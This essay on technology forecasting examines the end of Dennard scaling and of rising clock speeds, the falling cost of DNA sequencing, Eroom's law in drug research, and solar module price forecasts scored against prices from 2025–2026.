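A processor's clock speed is the number of steps it takes each second. For decades, clock speeds rose along with transistor counts, for a reason that Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM set out in 1974. The power a transistor uses for switching is proportional to its capacitance (the charge it must move per volt) multiplied by the square of the voltage and by the frequency.

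Suppose that engineers shrink a transistor's length and width to 70% of what they were, and reduce its voltage in the same proportion. Its capacitance also falls to 70%, and it can switch 1/0.7, or about 1.4, times as fast. The power it uses becomes:

0.7 × 0.7² × (1/0.7) = 0.49

The transistor also takes up 0.49 of its old area, so the power per square millimetre stays the same. A new generation of chips could therefore have twice as many transistors running 1.4 times as fast, without getting hotter. This is Dennard scaling, and Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) explains it in more detail.

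Each time designers shrank the transistor, they also had to lower its voltage. *The Incredible Shrinking Transistor* describes how the operating voltage fell from 5 volts in the early 1990s to about 1.2 volts around 2005, by which time clock speeds had reached 3 gigahertz (billions of steps a second). But a transistor leaks a little current even when it is off, and the leak grows quickly as designers lower the voltage at which it turns on. The rate of that growth depends on temperature, and making the transistor smaller doesn't reduce it. By the mid-2000s, leakage used so much power that designers could no longer lower the voltage as fast as they shrank the transistor.

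According to Gustavus Adolphus College's *Approximate Microprocessor Technology Trends*, each generation of chips could once perform about 2.8 times as many transistor switches for the same energy, enough for twice as many transistors at 1.4 times the speed. Later the gain was only about twofold, so doubling the number of transistors used all of it and the clock speed could not increase.

In April 2001, when its fastest Pentium 4 ran at 1.5 gigahertz, Intel forecast that processors made with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography would reach up to 10 gigahertz in 2005–2006. Processors reached about a third of that speed. The industry as a whole was also optimistic. Kurzweil charted clock speeds in one of his books, and the source note to *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic* shows that he took the figures for 2001 to 2016 from the industry's 2002 roadmap. More than a third of the chart's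 apparent 40-year trend was therefore a forecast.

The physics behind the break was already known. The forum comment *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?* quotes a warning in Dennard's 1974 paper that leakage would not shrink with the transistor. It also cites a 1995 paper, co-written by Dennard, that discussed in detail the resulting trade-off between performance and power. Forecasters could have known that clock speeds would become hard to raise, though it was harder to work out when.

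But experts had also warned about a physical limit to optical lithography, and engineers got round that one for decades. The predicted limit on line width assumed particular values for the lens and the resist, which engineers could improve. The limit on voltage came from the behaviour of electrons at a given temperature, and people did not want home computers that had to be kept very cold. Forecasters can usefully ask which of the numbers behind a supposed limit people are able to change, though the answer is easier to see in hindsight. In 1977, for example, experts sincerely believed that lenses were a mature technology.

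Transistor counts kept rising after clock speeds levelled off. Rupp, in *42 Years of Microprocessor Trend Data*, finds that they were still growing exponentially when processors had reached 19 billion transistors. Designers used the extra transistors mainly to put more cores (separate processors) on each chip. This helps programs that can split their work between cores much more than programs that have to do everything in sequence. Rupp attributes most of the later improvement in a standard test of single-core speed to software that automatically rearranged programs to do more at once.

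A forecast in 2000 that chips would have billions of transistors by 2015 would have been correct, but a forecast that they would run at tens of gigahertz would have been badly wrong, although both could have cited Moore's law. People also can't settle whether the law still holds until they agree on a metric. In 2022 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, considered it dead, while his counterpart at Intel, Pat Gelsinger, disagreed.

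### Roadmaps and research effort

Moore's law may have been so regular partly because the industry planned around it. The Computer History Museum describes it as a self-fulfilling prophecy. Bohr (2007), in *A 30 Year Retrospective on Dennard's MOSFET Scaling Paper*, writes that Dennard's scaling rules also became a roadmap. New generations of chips appeared about every three years in the 1970s and 1980s, and later every two.

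A shared timetable is particularly useful in an industry whose firms have to move together. A machine that prints finer lines is of little use until other companies have developed matching masks, resists and design software. Semiconductor Digest's *Technology interdependence and the evolution of semiconductor lithography* cites projection scanners, which required mask makers to refine their methods until they could deliver "perfect" masks. The scanners took four years to dominate the market. With a roadmap, each supplier knows when the others expect to be ready. A chip maker that believes its rivals will keep to the timetable also has a strong reason to spend whatever it needs to keep up. In 2012, for example, Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed to help fund ASML's research on EUV for five years and took stakes in the company.

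This can't be the whole explanation. The five points on Moore's first chart predate Moore's law as a target, and many of the other technologies in Farmer and Lafond's data improved steadily without an industry roadmap. Roadmaps also didn't guarantee success, since the industry had them for EUV and clock speeds and missed both. A target seems to help most when there are several ways to meet it, because firms can then move money from a late method to one that works. Chip makers had several ways to increase transistor density, but they had no substitute for lowering the voltage.

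Steady progress also took more and more work. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) estimate that doubling the density of a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If that increase took about 45 years, the research effort grew by 6% to 7% a year. They treat progress as proportional to the number of researchers, so with the research staff of the early 1970s, the industry's next doubling would take about 36 years instead of two.

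Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder". By its count, chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s. The next doubling would bring them to 64 million times the original density, and there is no obvious reason why it should require the same effort as the first doubling.

Whether exponential growth is called normal or remarkable matters little to a forecaster, because chip makers sustained it by increasing their research either way. A forecast that density will keep doubling every two years therefore depends on companies continuing to raise their research budgets, which requires them to sell more chips. If sales stopped growing, the trend could slow even if engineers had not reached a new physical limit. A modern version of Moore's 1975 breakdown would need to include research effort, which the original omitted.

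### Advances in electronic components

Growth that is steady over decades can be very uneven from year to year. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, looked for such unevenness in about 1.74 million records from the catalogues of two large distributors of electronic components. For each capability, such as the clock rate of a memory chip, they took the level that the best 1% of each year's products reached, and defined the frontier as the best such level so far. They counted a year as a substantial advance if the frontier improved by more than about 26%.

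A detailed study of 29 capabilities found 63 unbroken runs of years with substantial advances, 49 of which lasted a single year. The share of single-year runs stayed between 72% and 83% as the threshold for a substantial advance varied from about 12% to 100%. In 73 three-year periods that began with an advance, the first year supplied 79% of the total gain on average, compared with the third it would have supplied if progress had been even.

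The 79% somewhat overstates how sudden progress is. M'Hamdi and Jeong chose periods that began with a large gain, so the first year was bound to account for much of the total. Yearly data also can't distinguish a jump in one week from steady progress over 12 months. Not every capability moved in steps. Memory clock rates rose more gradually, and the output current of one kind of voltage regulator hardly changed. Even so, the figures are much closer to Schumpeter's jerks and jumps than to Gilfillan's small additions, at least for single components.

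M'Hamdi and Jeong then tested whether anyone could have predicted the advances in 204 capabilities. Their basic model estimated the chance of an advance in a given year from four facts about the frontier's history, such as how recently it had moved. A larger model added 20 market indicators, including the number of products, the competition between manufacturers and changes in typical products. For each year from 2005 to 2023, they fitted both models only to data from earlier years and compared the predictions with what happened.

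They scored the models by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen case in which an advance happened than to a randomly chosen case in which it did not. A perfect model scores 1, and one that guesses scores 0.5. Adding the market indicators lowered the AUC by 0.042 on average, with a 95% range of 0.015 to 0.074, and made it worse in 15 of the 19 years.

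The larger model was also overconfident. When it predicted a 30% to 40% chance of an advance, one followed only 10% of the time. Advances happened in about 11% of all cases, so they were no more likely after these predictions than on average. The likely reason is overfitting, since the model had 24 variables and few advances to learn from. Nagy and colleagues had the same problem with their combined formula.

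M'Hamdi and Jeong found no grounds for forecasters to call a component "due" for a breakthrough because it had gone a long time without one. They tested whether the hazard rate, the chance of an advance next year given that it has not happened yet, changed with the time since the last advance. The hazard rate seemed to fall slightly, but this effect disappeared once they allowed for slow changes in the overall rate of progress.

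These results show that a large amount of public information about products can fail to improve on forecasts made from a short history of the frontier. They don't prove that such advances are unpredictable in principle, because the catalogues contain no data on prices, sales or what buyers wanted, and someone inside a company presumably knows what it will launch next year.

### AI chips and the memory shortage

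Memory chips became much more expensive during the shortage of 2025 and 2026, as companies building data centres for AI bought up the supply. Prices had fallen for decades, so forecasters have to decide whether the increase is a temporary departure from that trend or a lasting change in it.

Suppose that memory normally gets 30% cheaper every year, but a shortage doubles its price one year instead. It now costs 2/0.7, or almost 2.9, times what the trend implied. If the price follows a random walk with drift, it will resume falling at the old rate but stay about 2.9 times what the old trend implied. If it returns to the old trend, it will fall unusually fast for a few years. If the slope has changed and the price now falls more slowly, the old forecasts will get worse every year.

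While the shortage lasts, it is impossible to tell these cases apart from the price alone, but the cost of production can help. A shortage raises the price of chips without making them harder to manufacture. The extra profit pays for new factories, which should bring the price back down, so the random walk probably overstates how permanent this kind of shock is. If factories running at full capacity had stopped reducing the cost of storing each bit, that would be evidence of a break. High prices could still last for years if demand grows as fast as new factories add supply.

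AI chips need a lot of memory, so a memory shortage raises their cost even if processors keep getting cheaper to make. Their performance per dollar also depends on the designer's profit margin and on how precisely the chip calculates, since less precise arithmetic needs fewer transistors. If a new chip does three times as many calculations as its predecessor and sells for twice the price, performance per dollar has risen by 50%, whatever has happened to the cost of a transistor. A buyer planning a data centre should extrapolate performance per dollar, with the price of memory included, instead of relying on Moore's law.

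## DNA sequencing

Sequencing DNA means reading the order of its bases, the four chemical units that encode genetic information. The cost of sequencing has fallen even faster than that of transistors, but much less evenly. The best record comes from the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), which led the US government's part in the Human Genome Project. This international project produced a working draft of the human genome in 2000 and a finished version in 2003. From 2001 to 2022, NHGRI collected cost data from the sequencing centres it funded. Wetterstrand and LoTempio give the full series in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*.

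| Date | Cost of sequencing a human-sized genome |
|---|---|
| September 2001 | $95.3 million |
| October 2004 | $18.5 million |
| October 2007 | $7.1 million |
| April 2008 | $1.4 million |
| October 2009 | $70,333 |
| January 2012 | $7,666 |
| April 2015 | $4,211 |
| October 2015 | $1,245 |
| May 2022 | about $540 |

Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing* (2023) notes that the figures are not adjusted for inflation. The changes in cost are so large that adjusting for it would make little difference.

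### What the series counts

NHGRI calculates the cost of sequencing a human genome from the cost of reading a megabase, or a million bases. It multiplies this by 3,000, roughly the number of megabases in the genome, and by the coverage, the average number of times a machine must read each base for a reliable result. In October 2007 a megabase cost $397 and the coverage was 6, so a genome cost $397 × 3,000 × 6, or about $7.1 million.

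The series is therefore an estimate, and for many of these years the centres were mostly sequencing other species. In October 2005 NHGRI put the cost of a human-sized genome at $13.8 million. The dog genome, which is similar in size and came out that year, cost about $30 million, partly because the work began when prices were higher.

According to NHGRI's *Cost Categories*, the cost figures include labour, chemicals, overheads, initial data processing and the price of the machines spread over three years. They leave out quality control, the development of new methods and most of the analysis, including finding out what a person's genetic variants mean. Since 2008 NHGRI has also assumed that scientists can compare the DNA they read with an existing human genome. The working draft of the first human genome cost about $300 million, and finishing it cost another $150 million.

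### The change of method in 2008

Until October 2007, the series reflects Sanger sequencing. A laboratory makes many copies of a piece of DNA in a mixture that contains some dyed bases, which stop the copying wherever they attach. This produces strands of every length, each ending in a dye whose colour identifies its last base. A machine sorts the strands by length in a thin tube called a capillary, and a laser reads the colours in order. Each capillary handles one piece of DNA at a time and yields 500 to 600 bases.

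From January 2008 the series reflects massively parallel methods. Genetic Literacy Project's *The $100 genome* (2023) describes the version that came to dominate. A laboratory breaks the DNA into short fragments and spreads them over a glass surface. A sequencing machine then adds one dyed base to every fragment, photographs the whole surface, and repeats, so each photograph reveals one more base of every fragment.

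A Sanger machine with 96 capillaries reads about 53,000 bases in a run. A parallel machine that reads 100 bases from each of 100 million fragments produces 10 billion. The run takes longer, but the fragments share the same chemicals, camera and operator, so each base costs far less. However, short fragments are harder to place in the genome, so NHGRI raised the coverage from 6 to 10 in January 2008 and to 30 that April.

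That adjustment makes the choice of metric matter. Between October 2007 and April 2008, the cost of sequencing a megabase fell 26-fold, from $397 to $15, while the cost of sequencing a genome fell only fivefold. In the year after the switch, the centres sequenced almost five times as much DNA as in the previous six years combined.

### Forecasts from 2007 and 2012

A forecaster in October 2007 would have seen the cost of a genome fall by about 35% a year since 2001, a drift of −0.426. Extending that trend for four years gives:

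$7.15 million × e^(−0.426 × 4) = $1.30 million

The actual cost in October 2011 was $7,743, nearly 170 times lower than projected. At the old rate, it would not have fallen that far until late 2023.

An error range would not have helped a forecaster in 2007. The yearly changes up to then had a volatility of only about 0.18, so Farmer and Lafond's formula with independent shocks gives an error factor of 1.6, or a range of about $0.8 million to $2.1 million. Their own volatility estimate for sequencing is more than four times as high, but it comes from a record that includes the jump. The forecaster had only a short, fairly smooth record and could not have learned from it that the next four years would be so different.

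The sequencing machines were a better guide. In 2005 the NHGRI centres began reporting which types they had, and the institute often collected figures on new models before the centres put them into production. In 2004 NHGRI had also started funding new methods, aiming for a $100,000 genome in about five years and a $1,000 genome in about ten. The cost fell below $100,000 in 2009 and came close to $1,000 in late 2015. People who knew which methods were under development had good reason to expect costs to fall faster than the old trend implied, although targets are not forecasts and the chip industry missed several of its own.

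By January 2012 the cost had been falling by 80% a year since the switch. Extending that rate gives $61 for January 2015, when the actual figure was $3,970. For May 2022 it gives about a twentieth of a cent, more than a million times too low. Extending the rate for the whole record since 2001 gives 62 cents, still nearly 900 times too low. From 2012 to 2022 the cost fell by about 23% a year, more slowly than in the years of Sanger sequencing.

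Even within those ten years, the cost fell unevenly. It fell by less than half in the three years to April 2015, then by two thirds in a single quarter, when the figures began to include Illumina's HiSeq X Ten machines. The chemistry was largely the same as before, and the saving came from running many machines in parallel. Over the next six and a half years, the cost fell by only about 12% a year.

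### Wright's law and the cost of a megabase

Lafond and colleagues had no production figures for DNA sequencing, but Wetterstrand and LoTempio's chapter gives the cumulative output of the NHGRI centres, which allows a rough test of Wright's law:

| Period | Growth in cumulative output | Learning rate, per megabase |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | 35-fold | 40% |
| October 2007 to January 2012 | 1,022-fold | 57% |
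| January 2012 to May 2022 | 35-fold | 41% |

The learning rate was almost the same before and after the steep fall. Someone who used the Sanger-era rate in 2012, and knew how much the centres would produce, would have predicted about $580 per genome for May 2022, very close to the actual figure. A forecast made in 2007 by the same method would have been about $2.50 per megabase for January 2012, when the actual cost was 9 cents. Moore's law gives $65, so Wright's law was much more accurate, but its forecast was still too high by a factor of almost 30.

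This comparison makes Wright's law look better than it should, because nobody in 2007 would have expected output to grow a thousandfold in a little over four years. Output grew that much largely because sequencing had become so cheap. The NHGRI centres also account for only part of the world's sequencing, so the matching learning rates may be partly a coincidence.

### Carlson's curves

Rob Carlson, a researcher in Berkeley, California, was the first person to publish a chart of exponential progress in sequencing. He started collecting figures in 2000 by telephoning laboratories and searching technical notes. When he submitted the work in 2003, a reviewer objected that there was no known evidence of exponential improvement. Journalists later named his charts "Carlson curves".

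Carlson (2005), in *"Carlson Curves" and Synthetic Biology*, warned that the curves were not a quantitative prediction and that he was not proposing a Moore's law for biology. He guessed that they were a lower bound on future progress, since a biology laboratory costs far less than a chip factory and can change its methods sooner. He was right about sequencing, according to data he posted later (Carlson, 2022), in which the cost of reading a base fell from $1 in 1995 to 5 cents in 2003. At that rate of decline, it would have been about a third of a cent in 2010, but the cost he recorded for that year was less than a thousandth of that.

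The guess was much less accurate for the other half of his charts, the cost of writing DNA. Short made-to-order strands cost 15 cents a base in 2003 and 5 cents in 2017, a fall of about 8% a year. Carlson pointed out that makers were still using chemistry several decades old, and that demand for synthetic DNA does not grow the way demand for transistors does. Each new phone needs more transistors than the last, but a company that makes a drug in engineered cells needs only one correct copy of the DNA, because the cells copy it as they multiply.

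His view of sequencing changed with the figures. Early in 2013, in a post that appears on his blog alongside *On DNA and Transistors*, he thought little could be concluded from the apparent slowdown. A year later, on the same blog, synthesis (2014), he wrote that prices had stopped falling steeply and that anyone who still called the fall exponential should look at the data. By 2022 he was stressing that the curves did not mean prices had to keep falling. He also advised everyone to use NHGRI's figures instead of his own, which is sensible because his table shows the cost of sequencing falling a thousandfold between 2014 and 2015, while NHGRI's figures show it falling less than fivefold.

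### One dominant supplier

Carlson attributed the slowdown in 2014 to a lack of competition. Illumina, an American company, made so many of the machines in use that it effectively set the industry's price, and had little reason to lower it until a serious rival appeared. The NHGRI reports fit this account. The institute stopped collecting figures on the two competing parallel systems at the beginning of 2013 because Illumina's had taken over.

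Illumina's dominance lasted for years. In a 2019 complaint, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) put the company's share of the American market for next-generation DNA sequencing systems at more than 90%. The commission wanted to stop Illumina from buying a smaller rival, Pacific Biosciences, for $1.2 billion, and the companies abandoned the deal in January 2020 (FTC, *In the Matter of Illumina, Incorporated*).

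Prices began to fall again in 2022. A new company, Ultima Genomics, announced a $100 genome when the going rate was about $600. Its method used a silicon wafer in place of the expensive glass surface. Illumina then introduced machines that it said could sequence a genome for $200. In Axios' *There's a new competition for faster, cheaper DNA sequencing* (2022), Jay Shendure, a genome scientist at the University of Washington, called this a response to the competition. By 2025 the Swiss company Roche had also announced a rival method, and *Séquençage de l'ADN* (2025) described Illumina's near-monopoly as coming to an end.

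Market power cannot explain everything, because the sharp fall of 2015 came from Illumina when it had no strong competitor. A dominant firm may cut its price if it expects to sell much more. The Wright's law figures also suggest a simpler reason for some of the slowdown, that output was growing more slowly than in the years after 2008. The two explanations overlap, since lower prices would probably have led laboratories to sequence more.

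NHGRI's series ends in 2022, so the latest figures come from sellers. Illumina (2025) gives a price of around $200, compared with about $230 if the 2012–2022 trend is extended to the same month. In February 2026 Illumina launched a more complete kind of genome at a list price of $395, including chemicals and analysis. In October Ultima Genomics (2026) announced a $60 genome at 30-fold coverage, about a third of the price the trend implies. But sellers' prices often cover little more than the chemicals used in a run, while NHGRI also counted staff, machines and overheads. Some of the apparent progress since 2022 therefore comes from a change in what the figures include.

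### Medical predictions from the Human Genome Project

Cheap sequencing was expected to transform medicine. When President Bill Clinton announced the working draft of the human genome in June 2000, he said it would revolutionise the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most, if not all, human diseases. That prediction is too vague to score, but Francis Collins, then director of NHGRI, made more specific ones.

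In a 1999 lecture, *Medical and Societal Consequences of the Human Genome Project*, Collins imagined a 23-year-old smoker visiting a doctor in 2010. Genetic tests show that the man has a much higher than normal risk of lung cancer, which persuades him to give up smoking. Companies were selling genetic tests for common diseases by 2010, but most of the common variants they looked for changed a person's risk only slightly. *The impact of communicating genetic risks of disease on risk-reducing health behaviour* (Hollands et al., 2016) pooled the results of trials and found that telling people about their genetic risks had little or no effect on whether they stopped smoking, ate better or exercised more.

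In *Implications of the Human Genome Project for Medical Science* (2001), Collins and the geneticist Victor McKusick also made predictions for 2020. They expected new gene-based drugs for diabetes, high blood pressure and mental illness, and thought doctors would probably determine the molecular fingerprint of every tumour and match treatment to it. The first prediction largely failed, as patients with these conditions still mostly took kinds of drugs that had not come from genome research. The second came true for a minority of patients. In *Estimation of the Percentage of US Patients With Cancer Who Benefit From Genome-Driven Oncology* (2018), Marquart, Chen and Prasad estimated that about 8% of Americans with advanced cancer were eligible for a drug matched to their tumour's genome, and that about 5% would benefit.

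Limited knowledge of how diseases work, rather than the price of sequencing, held back Collins and McKusick's predictions. By October 2010 sequencing a genome cost about $29,000, far less than the trend of the early 2000s implied, yet Collins wrote that year that the project had not directly affected most people's health care. Many common diseases turned out to involve hundreds or thousands of variants with tiny effects, and sequencing more DNA revealed this but not what to do about it. Interpretation is expensive even when doctors know what to look for. Genetic Literacy Project reported in 2023 that interpretation and counselling often added several thousand dollars to the cost of sequencing a patient's DNA.

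Uses of sequencing that needed little new biology did better. In 1997 the chemical pathologist Dennis Lo and his colleagues found that a pregnant woman's blood contains DNA from the fetus. A laboratory can test the fetus for Down's syndrome by sequencing millions of DNA fragments from her blood and checking whether slightly more than expected come from chromosome 21. Companies began selling such tests in 2011, once sequencing was cheap enough. Someone who knew of both Lo's discovery and the cost trend could have predicted this test, but the trend alone gave no reason to expect fetal DNA in the mother's blood.

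### The falling productivity of drug research

While sequencing became cheaper, new drugs became more expensive to develop. *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (Scannell, Blanckley and colleagues, 2012) found that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per inflation-adjusted dollar of industry research and development spending had halved about every nine years since 1950, a total fall of around 80-fold. The paper called this trend Eroom's law, which is Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards.

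The decline is striking because the tools of drug research had improved so much. Scannell and colleagues noted that DNA sequencing had become more than a billion times faster since the 1970s, and that chemists could make hundreds of times as many candidate molecules per year. They proposed four main causes of the decline:

- New drugs have to improve on a growing stock of good, cheap old ones.
- Regulators have become more cautious after each safety problem.
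- Companies added staff and money without enough attention to what they were getting for it.
- The industry overestimated how much basic research and mass screening would raise a drug's chance of working in people.

In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) modelled drug discovery as a search for a few good candidates among many bad ones, using tests that imperfectly predict a drug's effects in patients. A change of 0.1 in the correlation between test results and patients' outcomes could matter as much as a tenfold or hundredfold change in the number of candidates tested. Companies could therefore screen many more molecules and find fewer drugs if the faster tests were slightly less realistic.

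A forecaster in 2001 who extended Eroom's law to 2010 would have done better than one who expected cheap sequencing to reverse it. But *Breaking Eroom's Law* (Ringel, Scannell and colleagues, 2020) found that this trend broke too, as productivity stopped falling around 2010 and then rose modestly. The paper credited several changes, including more drugs for rare diseases and better evidence, some of it genetic, about which proteins a drug should act on.

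*Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel et al., 2024) reports that a drug was 2.6 times as likely to get from clinical trials to approval if human genetics linked its target to the disease. If one drug in ten succeeds without such evidence, about one in four would succeed with it. A company with 100 genetically supported drugs in trials could then plan for roughly 26 approvals, but it would not know which diseases the approved drugs would treat.

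## Solar modules

A solar module is a panel of connected cells that turn sunlight into electricity. Module prices have fallen more slowly than DNA sequencing prices, but the record covers 70 years, including a severe silicon shortage and several changes of cell design. Prices are usually given in dollars per watt, which is the price of a module divided by the watts it produces in full sunlight. In 2015 Farmer and Lafond published a forecast of this figure, starting from the 2013 price, and enough time has passed to check the forecast against actual prices.

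### Prices since 1956

In 1956 a watt of solar capacity cost $256, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars. Two years later solar cells found their first practical use, on the American satellite Vanguard I. By 2013 the price was $0.82, according to Farmer and Lafond. Gapminder's *Solar panel price trend* (2023) gives yearly figures from 1975, in 2021 dollars:

| Year | Price per watt | Average yearly change since the previous row |
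|---|---|---|
| 1975 | $115.28 | |
| 1988 | $9.85 | −17% |
| 2004 | $4.11 | −5% |
| 2007 | $4.56 | +4% |
| 2013 | $0.73 | −26% |
| 2021 | $0.27 | −12% |

The average rate covers both long fast periods and long slow ones. The series also joins three sources, according to Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025). From 2010 it uses European prices, which until late 2013 were for thin-film modules, made with a thin coating of silicon instead of solid wafers. Some of the steep fall before 2013 may therefore reflect a change of product. Farmer and Lafond's price for 2013 is about 30% higher than the table's, in the same dollars.

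In November 2026 the main Chinese export price was $0.106 per watt, according to pv magazine's *China's TOPCon solar module export prices slip as makers clear low-efficiency stock* (2026). After adjusting for roughly 40% US inflation since 2013, this is about $0.076 in 2013 dollars, or about 1/25,000 of the 1956 price.

### The silicon shortage

Module prices rose between 2004 and 2007 because manufacturers ran short of polysilicon, the purified silicon that the chip industry also uses. Generous subsidies, above all in Germany, increased demand for modules much faster than refiners could build new plants. The world's solar capacity nearly tripled in those three years. By 2008 polysilicon cost more than $400 a kilogram on the open market. Modules then needed roughly 10 grams per watt, so at that price the silicon alone would have cost as much as a finished module, but manufacturers stayed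 in business by buying it on cheaper long-term contracts.

New refineries then opened, Chinese manufacturers expanded rapidly, and the module price fell by 84% between 2007 and 2013. A forecaster in 2007 who applied the average drift since 1975 to the latest price would have predicted about $2.49 for 2013, more than three times the actual figure. The same method in 2004, before the shortage, would have given $1.46. The older forecast was better because a random walk treats every shock as permanent, while the shortage's effect on the price mostly reversed. Forecasters face the same problem with the shortage of memory chips.

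Polysilicon became scarce again in the early 2020s. Its average price rose from about $11 a kilogram in 2020 to $39 in 2022, then fell to less than $5 in 2025, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) report *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026). This time the oversupply that followed was so large that Chinese companies often sold modules near or below the cost of making them.

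### Scoring the 2013 forecast

Farmer and Lafond used the random walk described earlier, with a drift of −0.10, a volatility of 0.15, 33 yearly changes and θ = 0.63, the share of each shock that carries over into the next year. The central forecast for 2026, 13 years ahead, is:

$0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 13) = $0.22 per watt

This is a median, so the method gives equal chances of a higher and a lower price. The error range takes three steps. The first combines future shocks with the uncertainty in the drift:

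A = 13 + 13²/33 = 18.1

The second allows for shocks that carry over:

A* = −2θ + (1 + 2 × (32/33) × θ + θ²) × A = −1.26 + 2.62 × 18.1 = 46.2

The third converts this into a standard deviation for the logarithm of the price:

0.15 × √(46.2 / (1 + θ²)) = 0.86

Since e^0.86 is about 2.4, the price should fall between $0.09 and $0.53 about two thirds of the time. For 2030, the same steps give a median of $0.15 and a standard deviation of 1.03. A price of $0.82 would be 1.65 standard deviations above the median, and the probability of a price at least that high is about 5%.

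Scoring the forecast requires choosing a price. The Chinese export price is for modules loaded onto a ship. According to SMM's *Announcement on the Launch of FOB China Price Assessments for BC Modules* (2026), such prices exclude tax, freight, insurance and import duties. PV Tech's *European PV module prices inch downwards in September* (2026) reports that European buyers on the online marketplace sun.store paid an average of $0.128 in September for a common type of module that collects light on both sides. IRENA gives a much higher price for two-sided modules in Europe, $0.25 in early 2026.

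| Price | In 2013 dollars | Standard deviations below the median |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese exports, November 2026 | $0.076 | 1.3 |
| Two-sided modules on sun.store, September 2026 | $0.091 | 1.0 |
| Two-sided modules in Europe, IRENA, early 2026 | $0.18 | 0.2 |

The Chinese export price is probably the best guide to what modules cost worldwide, because China makes most of them. By that measure, the central forecast was almost three times too high, and the price is a little below the two-thirds range. But the method gave about a one in ten chance of a price this low, so the result is moderately surprising but doesn't refute the method. If Farmer and Lafond had assumed independent shocks, they would have put the chance at less than one in twenty. The wider range they adopted after testing other technologies made the solar forecast more accurate.

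Oversupply explains only part of the error. In October 2026, SMM's *Inventory Replenishment and High Production Pressure Cause Module Prices to Loosen Again* (2026) reported that Chinese prices were close to most makers' cash costs, the bills they must pay to keep producing. Even if a sustainable price were a fifth higher, it would be about 9 cents in 2013 dollars, still far below the median.

Solar modules will almost certainly be cheaper in 2030 than in 2013, since their price would have to rise almost elevenfold in four years to return to its 2013 level. Farmer and Lafond also imagined a rival technology that cost a third as much as solar modules in 2013 and never got cheaper. They expected modules to match its price around 2024. In Gapminder's series of European prices, modules did so in about 2020.

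### Experts and traders

In a 2008 study by Curtright and colleagues, experts also estimated the chance that modules would cost less than $0.30 per watt by 2030. Farmer and Lafond considered those estimates broadly comparable with their own of about 75%. Prices fell below $0.30 by 2021. Farmer and Lafond thought the ranges that other experts gave for the cost of solar electricity looked narrow next to their own.

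Meng and colleagues, who found that statistical forecasts of 2019 costs were more accurate than experts' forecasts, also compared the two approaches' forecasts for 2030 across ten energy technologies. The experts generally gave narrower ranges. The statistical methods forecast lower costs than the experts did for modular technologies, which factories produce in large numbers of small identical units. Solar modules are perhaps the clearest example, and the 2013 forecast suggests that even statistical methods can underestimate how much module costs will fall.

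Traders also forecast prices, over shorter periods. Between mid-December 2025 and 20 January 2026, the Chinese export price rose by more than 30% to $0.115, partly because China was about to stop refunding a 9% tax on exported modules and the silver in solar cells had become more expensive. pv magazine's *China TOPCon solar module prices climb over 30% since mid-December* (2026) quotes a large producer who thought buyers expected prices to keep rising. Yet the price in contracts for delivery at the end of 2026 was $0.106, which is what modules cost in mid-November that year. One accurate forecast proves little, but these traders knew about the tax change and the factories' unsold stock, neither of which appears in a long-run trend.

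In October, traders put the price for most of 2027 at $0.105, according to pv magazine's *China solar module prices steady as proposed price floors meet skepticism* (2026). That is 2% below the October price, while a drift of −0.10 would imply a fall of nearly 10% in a year, before inflation. The two forecasts can be compared at the end of 2027.

### Forecasts of solar deployment

Forecasters have made larger errors about how much solar capacity people will install than about what modules will cost. In its 2009 *World Energy Outlook*, when the world had about 23 gigawatts (billions of watts), the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected 244 gigawatts by 2030. The world passed that level in 2016. In 2025 alone it added 511 gigawatts, more than twice the total the IEA had projected for 2030.

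The IEA describes such figures as scenarios, not forecasts. Its 2009 scenario assumed that governments would adopt no new policies, but many did. Even so, people who used it to plan power grids or investments would have been badly misled, and the agency's later scenarios were also too low for many years.

Extending the growth trend produced the opposite error. Farmer and Lafond noted that if past growth continued, solar power could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. They contrasted this with an optimistic IEA scenario in which solar modules would generate 16% of electricity in 2050. If all the modules installed by the end of 2025 ran for a year at the average output of new solar plants, they would generate roughly a tenth of the world's electricity. Electricity is about a fifth of the energy people use, so this would be about 2% of the total. The extrapolation will therefore be too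 high by a factor of nearly ten, while solar could reach the IEA's 2050 level within a few years if growth continues at close to its recent rate.

Cumulative capacity grew by about 53% a year between 2004 and 2013, and by 27% a year between 2013 and 2025. Farmer and Lafond had warned that production seemed more likely than cost to depart from its exponential trend, but they gave no error range for production. A market share cannot exceed 100%, so its growth must eventually slow, whereas a price can keep halving.

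### Forecasts of the energy transition

Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition*, applied probabilistic versions of the experience curve to solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolysers. They first examined 2,905 projections of the cost of complete solar installations between 2010 and 2020, taken from the large economic models used to advise governments on climate policy. On average, the projected cost fell by 2.6% a year, and no projection had it falling by as much as 6%. The actual cost fell by about 15% a year. Over ten years, a rate of 2.6% gives a total fall of 23%, while 15% gives 80%.

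These errors arose partly because many of the models set a minimum cost for solar power. Actual costs fell below one minimum after another. Optical lithography also repeatedly passed its supposed limits.

Way and colleagues then compared a rapid replacement of fossil fuels with a future in which the energy system changed little. They estimated that the rapid transition would probably save many trillions of dollars, about 12 trillion by one central estimate, even without counting the benefits of less climate change. The savings came largely from building solar, wind and storage faster, which lowered their costs further along their experience curves.

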